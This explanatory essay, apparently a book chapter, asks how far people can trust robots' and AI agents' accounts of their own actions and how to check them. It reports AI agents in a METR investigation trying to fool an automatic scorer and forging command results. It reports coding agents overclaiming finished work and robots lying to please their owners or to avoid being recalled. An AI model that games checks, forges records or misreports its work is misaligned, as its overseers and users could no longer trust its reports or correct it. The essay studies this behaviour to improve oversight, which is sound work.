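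The agents were taking a test of hacking skills, and many had received impossible tasks by mistake. Someone with only a list of their actions might have guessed that they attacked Hugging Face to steal the answers. METR concluded from their messages and reasoning that they mainly wanted to find out how the automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it. They already had a way to produce correct answers, but they wrongly believed that OpenAI's scorer would also check how they had obtained them. This false belief would have been very hard to discover from their actions alone.

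The agents wrote these messages while they were working, and other agents acted on them. Some agents risked failing their own tasks to gather information about the scorer for the others, which fits the motive they stated. This record is better evidence than a single explanation given afterward, but it isn't a test like the one engineers can run on a robot by changing the reason it cited. METR couldn't rerun or question the main model involved because OpenAI had shut it down and restricted access to it.

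METR's records had several of the faults found in robots' logs. They covered just over 90 per cent of the agents' activity on the main message board, and most transcripts had small gaps. The records also lacked times for individual actions, so the investigators estimated the times and checked their method against 20 exact ones from OpenAI.

Some agents had also falsified their records. In about 7 per cent of the transcripts, at least one command appeared with a result it hadn't produced. The cases METR found were small and obvious tests, but it couldn't rule out subtler ones. A hash chain would not have exposed the false results, because they were already in the transcripts when the system first saved them. However, the agents made little effort to disguise their reasoning, and one remarked in its chain of thought that its forgery had worked, which helped to correct the record of its actions.

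The transcripts were far too long for the three investigators to read, so they gave most of the analysis to other AI agents, which produced more than a thousand pages. One agent overlooked a large amount of data, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. They also tended to adopt the point of view of whichever agent they were reading about. METR expects that some of their errors remain undetected, but it could not have done the work in the time available without these agents.

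Dennett was right that recordings could become more than people could interpret. He expected the robot to help by explaining itself, but METR had to rely on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had taken part in the attack, to interpret the recordings. METR could not rule out that the model had lied in some of its analysis.

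## Could a robot's account be false because it was built or trained to please?

Moravec's candle robot says it "likes to please its owner". Moravec offered this as part of an honest answer, but the same motive gives the robot a reason to choose answers its owner will enjoy. The robot rehearses its actions in a simulation that includes her beliefs and feelings, and it could rehearse its answers there too.

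Suppose the robot knocked over the lamp that afternoon and put out candles because there was no other light. When its owner asks about the candles, it could say that it broke the lamp or that she likes candlelight. In its simulation, the truth scores −5 for her pleasure. The flattering answer scores 3 if she never finds out about the lamp and −17 if she does. If p is the chance that she finds out:

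expected pleasure from the flattering answer = 3 × (1 − p) − 17 × p = 3 − 20p

This is better than −5 whenever p is below 0.4. A robot that chooses its answers only to please her will therefore mislead her whenever it estimates her chance of finding out at less than 40 per cent.

The result changes if the robot's goal is to do what she would want rather than to please her. She may well want to know about the lamp even though the news will annoy her. But builders can measure smiles, ratings and complaints much more easily than what she would want if she knew everything, and she can't complain about a lie she never discovers.

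### Four ways to arrive at a false account

*Explainable Autonomous Robots* describes a hypothetical robot that breaks a cup, buys a new one and says it did so because the old cup was dirty. A robot could come to give an account like this in four ways.

A designer could have *scripted* the false account. A company that wants fewer complaints might program its robots to give a harmless reason whenever they replace something. The robot would repeat the sentence without working anything out, and the designer would be responsible for the falsehood.

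The robot could have selected a true fact that misleads. "The old cup had a stain" might be true but still give the owner the wrong idea of the robot's goal. *Explainable Human-AI Interaction* (2024) distinguishes two ways for a robot to hide its goal from someone watching it. In obfuscation, the robot leaves several goals looking possible, while in deception it makes a wrong goal look more likely than the real one. If the same distinction is applied to spoken answers, "I was sorting out the kitchen" would obfuscate and the remark about the stain would deceive, even though both are true.

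Training could have favoured the answer. If people rated answers about dirty cups higher than answers about broken ones, the robot would learn to talk about dirt, even without a goal of hiding the breakage.

Or the robot could have an aim that the truth would hinder. For example, it might aim to stay in service and predict that its owner would return it if she knew it broke things.

Whether all of these count as lies depends on the definition. *Truthful AI* (2021) defines a lie as a false statement "strategically selected and optimised for the speaker's benefit", with little or no effort to make it true. An answer might qualify if training selected it because it earned high ratings, even if the robot has no belief about the cup. Anthropic instead tested lie-detection methods on statements that models believe to be false. *Truthful AI* also calls a false statement *negligent* if it was unacceptably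 likely to be false and the system could feasibly have realised this.

### Explaining by changing what the listener believes

Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues (2017), in *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation*, treat an explanation as a correction to the listener's picture of the robot. The robot plans with a model of its situation, its goal, and what each action requires, achieves and costs. The listener has her own version of this model. The robot's plan is the cheapest one in its own model, but it will puzzle her if her version contains a cheaper one. The size of the puzzle, measured in her model, is:

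gap = cost of the robot's plan − cost of the cheapest plan

An explanation is a set of changes to the listener's model that narrows the gap between the robot's plan and the best plan in her model. A complete explanation closes the gap. Every change must bring her model closer to the robot's. For example, the Fetch robot has to tuck in its arms and lower its torso before it moves, or it may topple over. Someone who doesn't know this will wonder why it does so. Telling her that the robot can't move until it has tucked in its arms is enough to make its plan the best one in her model.

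Suppose the candle robot carries the candles from the kitchen to the dining room through the hall, which takes four minutes. Its owner knows two quicker routes, both through the kitchen door, one to the left of the kitchen table and one to the right. She doesn't know that chairs are blocking both. The table shows how many minutes she would think each route takes after hearing each explanation.

| What the robot tells her | Left of the table | Right of the table | Hall | Gap |
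|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 | 2 | 4 | 3 |
| "A chair is blocking the left side." | Blocked | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| "Chairs are blocking both sides." | Blocked | Blocked | 4 | 0 |
| "The kitchen door is locked." | Blocked | Blocked | 4 | 0 |

A robot that falsely says a door was locked can make its route look as sensible as the true explanation would. Chakraborti and Kambhampati (2018), in *Algorithms for the Greater Good!*, point out that a robot could produce such lies with the same method it uses for honest explanations, if its builders dropped the rule that any change to the listener's understanding must agree with the robot's own model. The robot could then use statements it knows to be false whenever they make an explanation shorter or easier. *Challenges of Human-Aware AI Systems* (2019) gives the example of a personal assistant that tells its user white lies to get them to eat more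 healthily.

If the robot tells its owner that the door was locked, she will check the lock and leave the chairs where they are, so the robot will have to go the long way again tomorrow. If she left the chairs out herself, the lie also spares her the blame, which gives a robot built or trained to please her another reason to tell it.

The rule prevents lies but not a misleading choice of facts. If the robot left the chairs there itself, "chairs are blocking both sides" is still true and complete. Chakraborti and colleagues' program can search for the shortest complete explanation, which would leave out who moved the chairs because that makes no difference to which route is quickest. The rule also compares explanations with the robot's model, not with the world, so if the robot mistook shadows for chairs, its explanation would be false but not a lie. A learned policy has no explicit model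 of its reasons to check an explanation against, but a narrator could still work out which sentence would satisfy the owner.

### When do people accept a white lie?

Chakraborti and Kambhampati described a similar lie to 147 people recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. Participants imagined searching a building with a teammate after an earthquake. The teammate asks about a roundabout route. A truthful answer would have to list several piles of rubble, while a false one could just say that one door is blocked. One group imagined telling this lie to a human teammate and another to a robot. A third group judged a robot that told it to a human.

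Participants tended to accept the lie, especially when the teammate being lied to was a robot, in which case about 60 per cent approved. When participants learned that the teammate would probably find out, only those with a robot teammate still tended to approve. Across all the scenarios, including one in which the teammate was falsely told that an area was clear, most people were either for or against the deception. They judged a robot that deceived a human almost exactly as they judged a person who did so.

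People were more comfortable with an explanation that was accurate but unfaithful, meaning that it was true of the building but the speaker hadn't used it when planning. One example was that two parts of the building don't connect on the upper floor plan. Only 15 per cent of those with a human teammate objected to this kind of explanation, and support was about ten points higher when a robot gave it.

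Chakraborti and Kambhampati (2019), in *(When) Can AI Bots Lie?*, stress that a robot's lying doesn't require malice and that builders could engineer it deliberately. The participants in their survey were considering an imaginary emergency, and nobody had lied to them. They stopped approving of lies to humans when the teammate found out, and an operator who reads her robot's logs is in that teammate's position. The survey's scenarios came, with slight modifications, from algorithms that Chakraborti had developed himself.

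### What software agents report about their own work

Evidence that trained systems misreport what they did comes from software agents that write and review code, not from robots. Like a household robot, these agents work unobserved and then report to a person.

In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) checked 435 reports that agents had given developers during real projects. They found that 162 of them (37 per cent) contained at least one claim that the agent's own records contradicted or didn't support.

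The researchers also studied cases in which an agent backed down after a user challenged its claim, to find out what kinds of false claims agents make. An agent trained to please might back down from a true claim too, so they checked each case against the records and set aside 56 that they couldn't settle. In 69 per cent of the other 339 cases, the agent had overstated what its work had achieved. It had misstated which actions it took, when it took them or what they changed in only 13 cases. One agent reported "Done" after its work passed 225 tests, but it had sent the work to the wrong place. A robot that left a parcel at the wrong office and reported a delivery would make the same kind of mistake.

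*Babysitting AI Agents* (2026) sorts users' complaints about agents and counts 679, or 10.3 per cent, in which an agent misrepresented what it had done. One user found that an agent had not updated one of 15 files after saying it had. Complaints can't show how common the problem is, because people don't complain about false reports they never check.

Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, tested 12 models by asking agents to review sets of files, such as the code for a payments service, and report how they had scoped the review. The instructions gave the agents no reason to lie, and the files were short enough for every model to read. The researchers counted a file as covered if the agent had seen even one line unique to it. Even so, agents missed at least one whole file in 67.9 per cent of 1,140 runs. They claimed to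 have reviewed everything in 52.8 per cent of these incomplete runs, didn't mention the gap in 27.5 per cent, and admitted it in the remaining 19.6 per cent.

Models misled in different ways. Grok-4.6 claimed a complete review in only 8 of its 82 incomplete runs and left the gap unmentioned in 54. Claude Opus 5 never left a gap unmentioned, but it claimed a complete review in 36 of its 61 incomplete runs. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58.2 per cent of the defects that researchers had planted in the files, compared with 32.4 per cent for agents that had covered every file.

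An agent can also hand parts of a job to other agents, much as a robot's planner hands movements to an action model. When Smyth and colleagues required agents to do this, the agents completed more reviews, but 83 to 100 per cent of the incomplete reviews, depending on the model, were still misleading. These rates apply only to five tasks, which the researchers made demanding because simpler ones didn't reliably produce false claims.

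Smyth and colleagues suspect that training causes the false reports. A grader that sees only the final report can't distinguish finished work from a convincing claim, so it may reward both and mark down an agent that admits a gap. Or perhaps the training tasks were so easy that agents always finished them and never had to learn the difference between finishing a task and claiming to have finished it. Either could produce false reports without any intention to deceive, but the researchers did not test these explanations.

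Some evidence supports the explanation about graders. As evidence that agents claim to have taken actions they never took, Smyth and colleagues cite the research lab Transluce's 2025 investigation of OpenAI's o3 model before its release. They report that OpenAI attributed o3's false claims to graders that rewarded attempts for looking successful. OpenAI responded by training models on impossible tasks and rewarding them for admitting failure. Its later GPT-5.6 models still misled in 93.6 per cent of their incomplete reviews, though they might have done worse without that training.

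### Training a model to confess

Builders can also ask for a second answer that they reward only for honesty. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes an experiment with a version of GPT-5 Thinking. After the model answers a user, it receives a separate request for a *confession*, which lists the instructions it should have followed, whether it followed them, and anything it was unsure about. Another model scores the confession, and this score doesn't affect the reward for the main answer, so a model that has cheated can get a higher reward by admitting it.

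In one example, a user asked for a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. The model labelled its sentences "(12)" and "(18)" without making them the right length. It reported in its confession that it had not met the requirement.

OpenAI tested the model on tasks designed to provoke bad behaviour. On average, the probability that it broke an instruction and then didn't confess was 4.4 per cent. If this is a share of all answers, the share of failures it confessed to depends on how often it misbehaved. If half the answers broke an instruction, the model confessed to about 91 per cent of them, but if only a tenth did, it confessed to about 56 per cent.

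In another experiment, OpenAI used a weak judge, and the model learned to fool it in its main answers, which got worse while appearing to improve. Its confessions became more accurate, even though the same judge scored them. OpenAI thinks this is because telling the truth, with evidence, is usually easier than inventing a consistent story that will get past the judge. OpenAI is reporting on its own method, and describes the work as a small-scale proof of concept.

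A robot's builders could train its planner this way, and its owner could ask for a confession each evening along with the usual friendly summary. She would learn more about what the robot had failed to do than about why. OpenAI says that confessions focus on whether a model broke its instructions, while a chain of thought can show how it reached its answer. The planner's confession also couldn't include information that only the action model had.

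### Was it a mistake or a deception?

Many false reports may be ordinary errors or confabulations. OpenAI found that when its model failed to confess, the model was almost always confused about the instructions or unaware of its mistake. ARMAR-7 falsely claimed that it hadn't tried to reach the fridge. Its builders attributed this to the way the robot searches its memory, though the claim could have looked like a cover-up.

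Ignorance is a weaker excuse for the agents that claimed complete reviews, because they could have checked the record of what they had read. They may have written their reports without doing so, which would be negligent rather than deceptive. An innocent explanation is harder to find for the agents in METR's investigation that forged command results.

An engineer could first check whether the robot had the correct information when it answered, and then whether its errors tend to go in one direction. If its errors are random, a robot that washed ten plates and miscounted should report nine about as often as eleven. If it almost always reports too many, the cause is more likely to be its training or its aims than chance. Researchers who look only for exaggerated claims, as Smyth and colleagues did, can't make this comparison.

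She could also change what happens to the robot if it tells the truth. Suppose she stages 100 breakages, and before half of them she tells the robot that its owner returns clumsy robots. If it hides ten breakages in each half, the threat made no difference, and a faulty memory or a fixed script could be to blame. If it hides 40 after the threat and five without it, its answers depend on the consequences. To test whether it hides breakages to please its owner or to stay in service, she could tell it that the owner hated the cup and would be glad to hear it was broken, but that the manufacturer recalls any robot that reports a breakage. A robot that answers only to please its owner would report the breakage, while one that answers to avoid a recall would hide it.

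A physical robot would need a test like the one Smyth and colleagues gave to software agents. An engineer could place one of 20 dishes out of the robot's reach, ask it to put all 20 away, and film the room. Innocent errors may be more common with robots than with coding agents, since a robot's log can be wrong about where a dish ended up. The engineer would therefore need to compare the robot's report with both the film and the log. If the robot reports putting away 20 dishes and its log also shows 20, the error may have come from its sensors. If the log shows 19, the robot had the correct number available when it gave its report.

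## Can people tell a sound account from an unsound one, and how can they check?

An engineer who films the kitchen can catch a robot that reports putting away 20 dishes when it put away 19. An operator usually has only the report and must judge it by how it sounds. Experiments suggest that people often judge reports poorly this way, but do better when an explanation contains evidence they can test.

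### What makes people trust an explanation?

Edmonds, Gao and colleagues (2019), in *A tale of two explanations*, trained a robot to open medicine bottles, some with safety caps that a person has to push or pinch while twisting. The robot learned from people who opened bottles while wearing a glove with force sensors. It combined a planner, which stored sequences of actions that tend to open a bottle, with a touch model, which predicted the next action from the forces on the gripper.

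The researchers divided 150 people into five groups. Everyone watched one video in which the robot opened a bottle and one in which it failed. Four groups also received an explanation, either on screen during the video or as a written summary afterwards. Participants rated from 0 to 100 how far they trusted the robot to open a bottle. They then watched new videos without explanations and predicted the robot's next action from a list of eight. Edmonds and colleagues give these averages:

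| Explanation | Trust | Correct predictions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 71.7 | 48.1% |
| Written summary afterwards | 70.1 | 59.3% |
| Forces on the gripper | 75.7 | 54.1% |
| The planner's steps | 81.9 | 64.1% |
| Forces and planner's steps | 82.6 | 64.4% |

People trusted the robot significantly more when they saw the planner's steps, but not when they saw the forces. Yet the touch model was just as important to the robot's success. The robot opened bottles significantly more often with the planner and the touch model together than with either alone, and neither alone did significantly better than the other. Edmonds and colleagues suggest that the planner's steps made the robot seem to be deciding rationally, while the forces may have been tedious to watch. The owner of the snapped candle might likewise ignore a display of grip force, although she would learn more about the accident from it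 than from the robot's plan.

Of these explanations, the written summary is most like the account an operator hears in the evening. It didn't raise trust, but people who read it predicted the robot's actions significantly better than people given no explanation. Edmonds and colleagues treat correct predictions as a second measure of trust, although a person could also correctly predict that a robot will do something useless. The explanations came from the robot's own models, so the experiment doesn't show whether people would have noticed a false one.

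Trust ratings can also miss changes in how people behave. Rosenthal and Carter (2020), in *Impact of explanation on trust of a novel mobile robot*, found that an explanation affected people's trust at first, but the effect faded over several trials. They detected changes in trust by giving participants two tasks at once, but the participants' survey answers did not reflect those changes.

### When do explanations help people catch mistakes?

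*Trust Calibration within a Human-Robot Team* (Wang, Pynadath and Hill, 2016) tested explanations from a robot that was sometimes wrong. Participants searched eight buildings in a simulated town with a robot scout, which checked each building and declared it safe or dangerous. They then chose whether to put on protective gear before going in. Putting on the gear took time, but entering a dangerous building without it was fatal and forced the team to start again.

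One version of the robot was always right, and another sometimes declared a dangerous building safe because its faulty camera missed gunmen. Each version gave only its verdict, its verdict with a confidence level such as 78 per cent, or its verdict with a report of what its camera, microphone and chemical sensor had detected. The researchers analysed results from 140 people, who each completed three missions with one robot. The table shows the results for the faulty robot.

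| What the robot added to its verdict | Correct decisions | Successful missions | Trust, from 1 to 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 71.9% | 52.2% | 4.31 |
| Its confidence | 91.9% | 97.1% | 6.15 |
| What its sensors detected | 87.0% | 93.7% | 6.07 |

Both explanations helped people decide when to ignore the robot. If the camera detected nobody but the microphone picked up an unfriendly conversation, a participant could put on the gear regardless of the robot's verdict. The same conflict lowered the robot's confidence. Each time participants entered a building, they found out whether the robot had been right, so they could learn which confidence levels to trust. The owner of a household robot rarely finds out so quickly whether the robot's reasons were right.

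The explanations also raised trust in the faulty robot almost to the level of the faultless one, whose trust scores were between 6.18 and 6.57. Wang and colleagues suggest that people trusted it more because the explanations made it more useful. That would be sensible, since a robot that warns you when it is unsure is safer to work with. But people who heard only the robot's confidence, given as a percentage, also felt that they understood how it made decisions, although the percentage didn't explain that or reveal that the camera was broken.

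These confidence levels came from the robot's own estimate of the danger. If a narrator had made up "78 per cent" because it sounded reasonable, it would not have helped anyone decide when to wear the gear.

### Convincing explanations of wrong answers

Explanations can also make false claims more persuasive. *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI* (2024) reports an experiment in which 1,192 people rated how far they believed true and false news headlines before and after seeing an AI system's verdict. Some received a wrong verdict alone, while others also received an explanation for it, written by the language model GPT-3. The deceptive systems that gave explanations were more convincing than honest ones. This may apply less to household robots, because an owner may know more about her own kitchen than about a news headline.

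Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, gave high-school graduates difficult problems in mathematics, physics and chemistry, with answers from the language model DeepSeek R1. These participants could follow an explanation but probably couldn't check the answer themselves. Each participant saw four right answers and four wrong ones, and earned a bonus for each answer they judged correctly. Each group had 25 people.

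| What came with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% |
| Arguments for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% |
| The model's reasoning text | 75.0% | 54.0% |
| A summary of that text | 66.0% | 51.0% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% |

Arguments for an answer made people more likely to accept it, whether it was right or wrong. Arguments both for and against it helped people accept more right answers and reject more wrong ones. Palod and colleagues also conclude that reasoning text persuades people regardless of whether the answer is correct, but in this table the reasoning text hardly changed how many wrong answers people accepted. The differences for wrong answers are small, and each group judged only about 100 of them, so a gap of seven points could easily be due to chance. The main results include no significance tests.

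The helpfulness ratings are the clearest warning for robot owners. Participants said that the text R1 produced while working on the problem helped them understand how the AI had reached its answer in 56.5 per cent of cases. The figure was 83.0 per cent for arguments that a different model, DeepSeek V3, wrote for each answer afterwards, much as a narrator explains actions it didn't choose.

An operator can use the two-sided method by asking for evidence against the robot's stated reason. If the candle robot says that its owner likes candlelit dinners, a narrator with access to the robot's log could point out that the robot also fetched candles for five breakfasts. The owner might then wonder what those breakfasts had in common with the dinners.

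### Can people spot the invented parts?

In *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models*, Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2025) studied explanations of two software agents in a simulated rescue mission, an engineer that clears rubble and a medic that treats victims. They fitted a decision tree to an agent's behaviour, took the path through the tree that led to the agent's current action, and had a language model put that path into words. For comparison, they gave the model examples of the agent's past situations and actions instead of the path.

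Twenty-nine participants predicted an agent's next action before and after reading an explanation. With an explanation from the tree, the odds of a correct prediction were about four times those with no explanation and 14 times those with an explanation from the examples. Explanations from the tree worked about as well as those written by a human expert.

Yet participants didn't significantly prefer the explanations from the tree to those from the examples. In interviews, some admitted that an explanation didn't match the agent's strategy but said they liked it as much or more because it could have been true of an agent with a different strategy. An operator who reasons this way would accept "I thought you'd like candlelight" because some robot might set out candles for that reason.

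The researchers also asked participants to mark false statements or bad reasoning. Participants were not significantly more likely to mark explanations that contained invented facts, and Zhang and colleagues conclude that people can't reliably detect them. The study is too small to confirm this. The odds of marking an explanation were 1.6 times as high when it contained invented facts, but the published standard error is compatible with a ratio anywhere from about 0.25 to 10. Still, operators shouldn't count on noticing invented facts as they listen.

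People may need a visible sign that an explanation is unsound. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) found that explanations made people rely more on a language model's answers, both right and wrong. People relied less on wrong answers when the model gave its sources or when its explanation contained contradictions. An operator can look for similar evidence by checking the robot's figures, repeating questions and watching what the robot does.

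### Answers that include their working

Perera and Veloso proposed that the CoBots give *checkable answers*, which contain both a result and the information needed to test it. In one example, someone asks about a robot's shortest task. The robot replies that the task took 42 seconds, and that it left office O713 at 1:41:01 pm, passed O711 at 1:41:16 and reached O706 at 1:41:43. The two parts of the journey took 15 and 27 seconds, which add up to 42.

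In another example, a person asks the robot how much time it has spent escorting people in total. The robot reports 14 tasks totaling 2,163 seconds, the longest 407 seconds and the shortest 4, with an average of 145.50. But 2,163 divided by 14 is 154.5, so the published average doesn't match the total, probably because someone swapped two digits. A reader can find this mistake with a calculator, without opening the log. The four-second escort is also worth checking, since a robot can hardly take a visitor anywhere in that time.

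An operator can use a checkable answer to catch bad arithmetic or a search that covered the wrong tasks. If she knows that the robot escorted 20 people and the robot reports 14, she can tell that something is wrong. But she won't catch an error in the log this way, because the robot takes all the supporting figures from that log.

Builders could extend the method to reasons. The candle robot might say that it used candles because an entry in its owner's profile, dated 3 May, lists candlelight as something she likes. She could check that the entry exists and correct it if it is wrong. But the robot could cite a real entry that had no influence on what it did.

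### Comparing the account with other records

An operator can catch some of the details a robot makes up by comparing its account with its log. If the robot says it was late because nobody would press the elevator button, but the log records only a blocked corridor, the account needs correcting. If the two agree, the log entry may still be wrong, even if a hash chain shows that nobody has changed it since it was recorded.

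A sensor outside the robot provides a more independent check. If a CoBot's log lists a parcel delivery on the sixth floor one afternoon, but the elevator's record shows no stop there that afternoon, one of them must be wrong. The operator can compare their clocks and ask the person who was expecting the parcel.

An outside sensor records only what its maker designed it to detect. A kitchen camera could confirm that the robot fetched the candles, but not that it did so to please its owner.

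### Replaying the episode with one thing changed

An owner can try a simple version of the engineer's test of the candle robot at home by changing the factor the robot cited and then a different one. If the robot says it fetched candles because she likes them, she can change that preference in its settings and ask it to lay the same table again. She can then restore the preference and take away the white cloth.

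This test can expose a reason that had no effect, even if the account sounds convincing and matches every record. The owner should repeat the dinner several times, including with nothing changed, as in the engineer's test. Even then, one sufficient reason can hide the effect of another.

The replay also has to use the same software. If the manufacturer has updated the robot since, the test shows what the new version does. An owner may also be unable to recreate the original scene, especially if she doesn't know which details mattered. A napkin that was on the table on Monday may be gone on Tuesday. With saved camera images and a copy of the original policy, an engineer could rerun the decision more exactly, though she would still need a simulator to repeat anything dangerous.

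### Asking the robot what it will do next

Arnold, Kasenberg and Scheutz (2021) argue in *Explaining in Time* that a robot's explanation commits it to how it will act later. They describe a robot that patrolled a boardwalk near Los Angeles and told people not to litter. When a fight broke out nearby, a bystander pressed the robot's buttons to call the police, but it made no call and kept going. If the robot had explained that it could only warn people about litter, the bystander would have known not to press the buttons again.

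An operator can test these commitments by asking the robot to predict its next action and then watching what it does. If the candle robot says it fetched candles because its owner likes them, it should predict that it will also fetch them for dinner on a bare table. If it was actually responding to the tablecloth, it would leave them in the drawer, and the prediction would fail.

The operator needs to choose a situation in which different reasons lead to different actions. Zhang and colleagues describe two versions of their engineer agent, one that clears rubble as soon as it finds it and one that explores every room first. At one point both move east, so correctly predicting that move doesn't show which strategy the agent is following, but their next moves differ.

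A prediction test can miss an unfaithful account if the narrator has learned the robot's habits. The narrator could correctly predict that the robot will put candles on every white tablecloth, and still falsely say that it fetches them to please its owner. Arnold and colleagues make a related point with an example from philosophy. Someone who knows the angle of the sun can work out a flagpole's height from its shadow, but the shadow doesn't explain why the flagpole is that tall.

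The prediction might also cause the robot to act as predicted, for instance if its planner uses the conversation as an instruction. The operator can avoid this by asking a copy of the narrator that can't send anything to the planner.

She can also make the prediction herself, using the robot's account. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) describes an experiment in which people guess a language model's answer to a follow-up question before and after seeing its explanation. They are told to guess what the model will answer, even if they think that answer is wrong. An owner needs to do the same with her robot, because if she predicts what a sensible robot would do, she will be testing her own common sense instead of the account.

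### Questions with known answers

An operator can check a robot's account by asking about events she already knows about. She might put six cups on the table, watch the robot clear them, and ask that evening how many it moved. She could also ask why it dropped a plate when it hadn't dropped one. To a question like this, SHRDLU replied that it couldn't explain a non-existent event, whereas a system that invents reasons might say the plate was wet.

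A perfect score on a short test is weaker evidence than it seems. A robot that gets 14 per cent of such questions wrong still has about a 5 per cent chance of answering 20 in a row correctly:

0.86²⁰ ≈ 0.05

Test questions also have to resemble the ones an engineer needs answered. A robot that counts cups correctly may still be wrong about why it moved them. To test the reasons it gives, she can create a situation in which she knows the cause. For example, she could tell a goal-tree robot that the lamp is broken, make sure that candles are the only other option, and later ask why it used them. This is harder with a learned policy, because she would first need a replay to find the cause. If the robot can recognise a test, it may also answer more carefully than usual.

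### Asking again in different words

Users can check a robot's account with little effort by asking the same question again in different words. ARMAR-7 said that it had not tried to reach the fridge, but when its user reworded the question, it reported a failed attempt. The contradiction showed that at least one search had gone wrong, but not which answer was right, so the user still had to look at the log.

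When an operator rewords a question to check a robot's answer, the new wording must keep the same meaning. "Why did you light the table?" and "Why did you use candles and not the lamp?" can have different true answers, one about dinner and the other about the owner's tastes. The operator should worry only if the answers can't both be true. She should also ask the reworded question in a new conversation, since a language model that can see its first answer may repeat it.

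Asking a robot the same question several times can reveal that its narrator invents a new reason each time, or that its search sometimes misses the right entry. It does little to expose a consistent mistake. If a company has scripted an excuse for broken cups, the robot will give it every time, and a narrator that always assumes people like candlelight will also repeat its mistake.

### How much should a check change her mind?

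The operator can combine what she hears with the result of a check by comparing how likely each would be if the stated reason were true or false. Let R be the reason that the robot fetched candles because its owner likes them. The following figures are illustrative:

- Before hearing the account, the owner thinks R is as likely to be true as false.
- The narrator gives R as the reason 80 per cent of the time when it is true and 50 per cent of the time when it is false.
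- A replay supports R 90 per cent of the time when it is true and 10 per cent of the time when it is false.

Imagine 1,000 such cases:

| | R is true | R is false | Chance that R is true |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 500 | 500 | 50% |
| The narrator gives R | 400 | 250 | 62% |
| The replay also supports R | 360 | 25 | 94% |

The narrator gives R in 650 cases, and R is true in 400 of them, or about 62 per cent. The replay supports R in 90 per cent of those 400 cases and in 10 per cent of the other 250. If the replay supports R, 385 cases remain, and R is true in 360 of them, or about 94 per cent. If it does not, 40 true and 225 false cases remain, and the chance that R is true is 15 per cent.

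The same calculation is shorter with odds, which here are the chance that R is true divided by the chance that it is false:

final odds = 1 × (0.8 ÷ 0.5) × (0.9 ÷ 0.1) = 14.4

The narrator multiplies the odds of R by 1.6, and the replay multiplies them by 9. If the owner had first given R a 10 per cent chance of being true, the two results together would raise that to about 62 per cent.

If a narrator gives R equally often whether R is true or false, hearing R doesn't change the odds that it is true, however good the explanation sounds. Zhang and colleagues found something close to this when they asked GPT-4 to explain the engineer and the medic without any record of their behaviour. In situations that fitted both strategies, GPT-4 identified the rescue-first strategy in 14 of 20 cases but never identified the explore-first strategy, because it tended to assume that the agents would put rescue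 work first. An operator would therefore have learned very little from a GPT-4 answer that an agent was putting rescue work first. With the decision tree, GPT-4 identified each strategy in 18 of 20 cases.

An engineer could estimate how often a narrator's accounts are correct by testing it on episodes with known causes. The estimate would apply only to similar episodes, so results from candle dinners might not show how far to trust its account of why the robot threw away the milk.

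### Two narrators, one log

Suppose the owner asks a second narrator and gets the same answer, that the robot fetched candles because she likes them. If the second narrator's mistakes were independent of the first's, she could multiply the odds by 1.6 again, and the chance that R is true would rise from 62 to 72 per cent.

But if both narrators read the same log, they are likely to make the same mistakes. A wrong entry will mislead both, and if the log doesn't mention the tablecloth, neither can suggest it. They may also have learned from similar text that people put out candles for a pleasant dinner. In the extreme case, the second narrator gives R whenever the first does. It would then agree in all 400 true cases and all 250 false ones, so the chance that R is true would stay at 62 per cent.

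Treating such answers as independent evidence can make an operator far too confident. If she asked ten narrators and multiplied the odds by 1.6 for each, she would be about 99 per cent sure of R. But if the narrators all shared the same mistakes, she would have no more evidence than after asking one.

The replay counts as separate evidence because it tests the policy that moves the robot's arm. It would be less independent if the engineer ran it in a simulator built only from the log. With no tablecloth in the log, the simulator wouldn't have one either, so she couldn't discover its effect by removing it.
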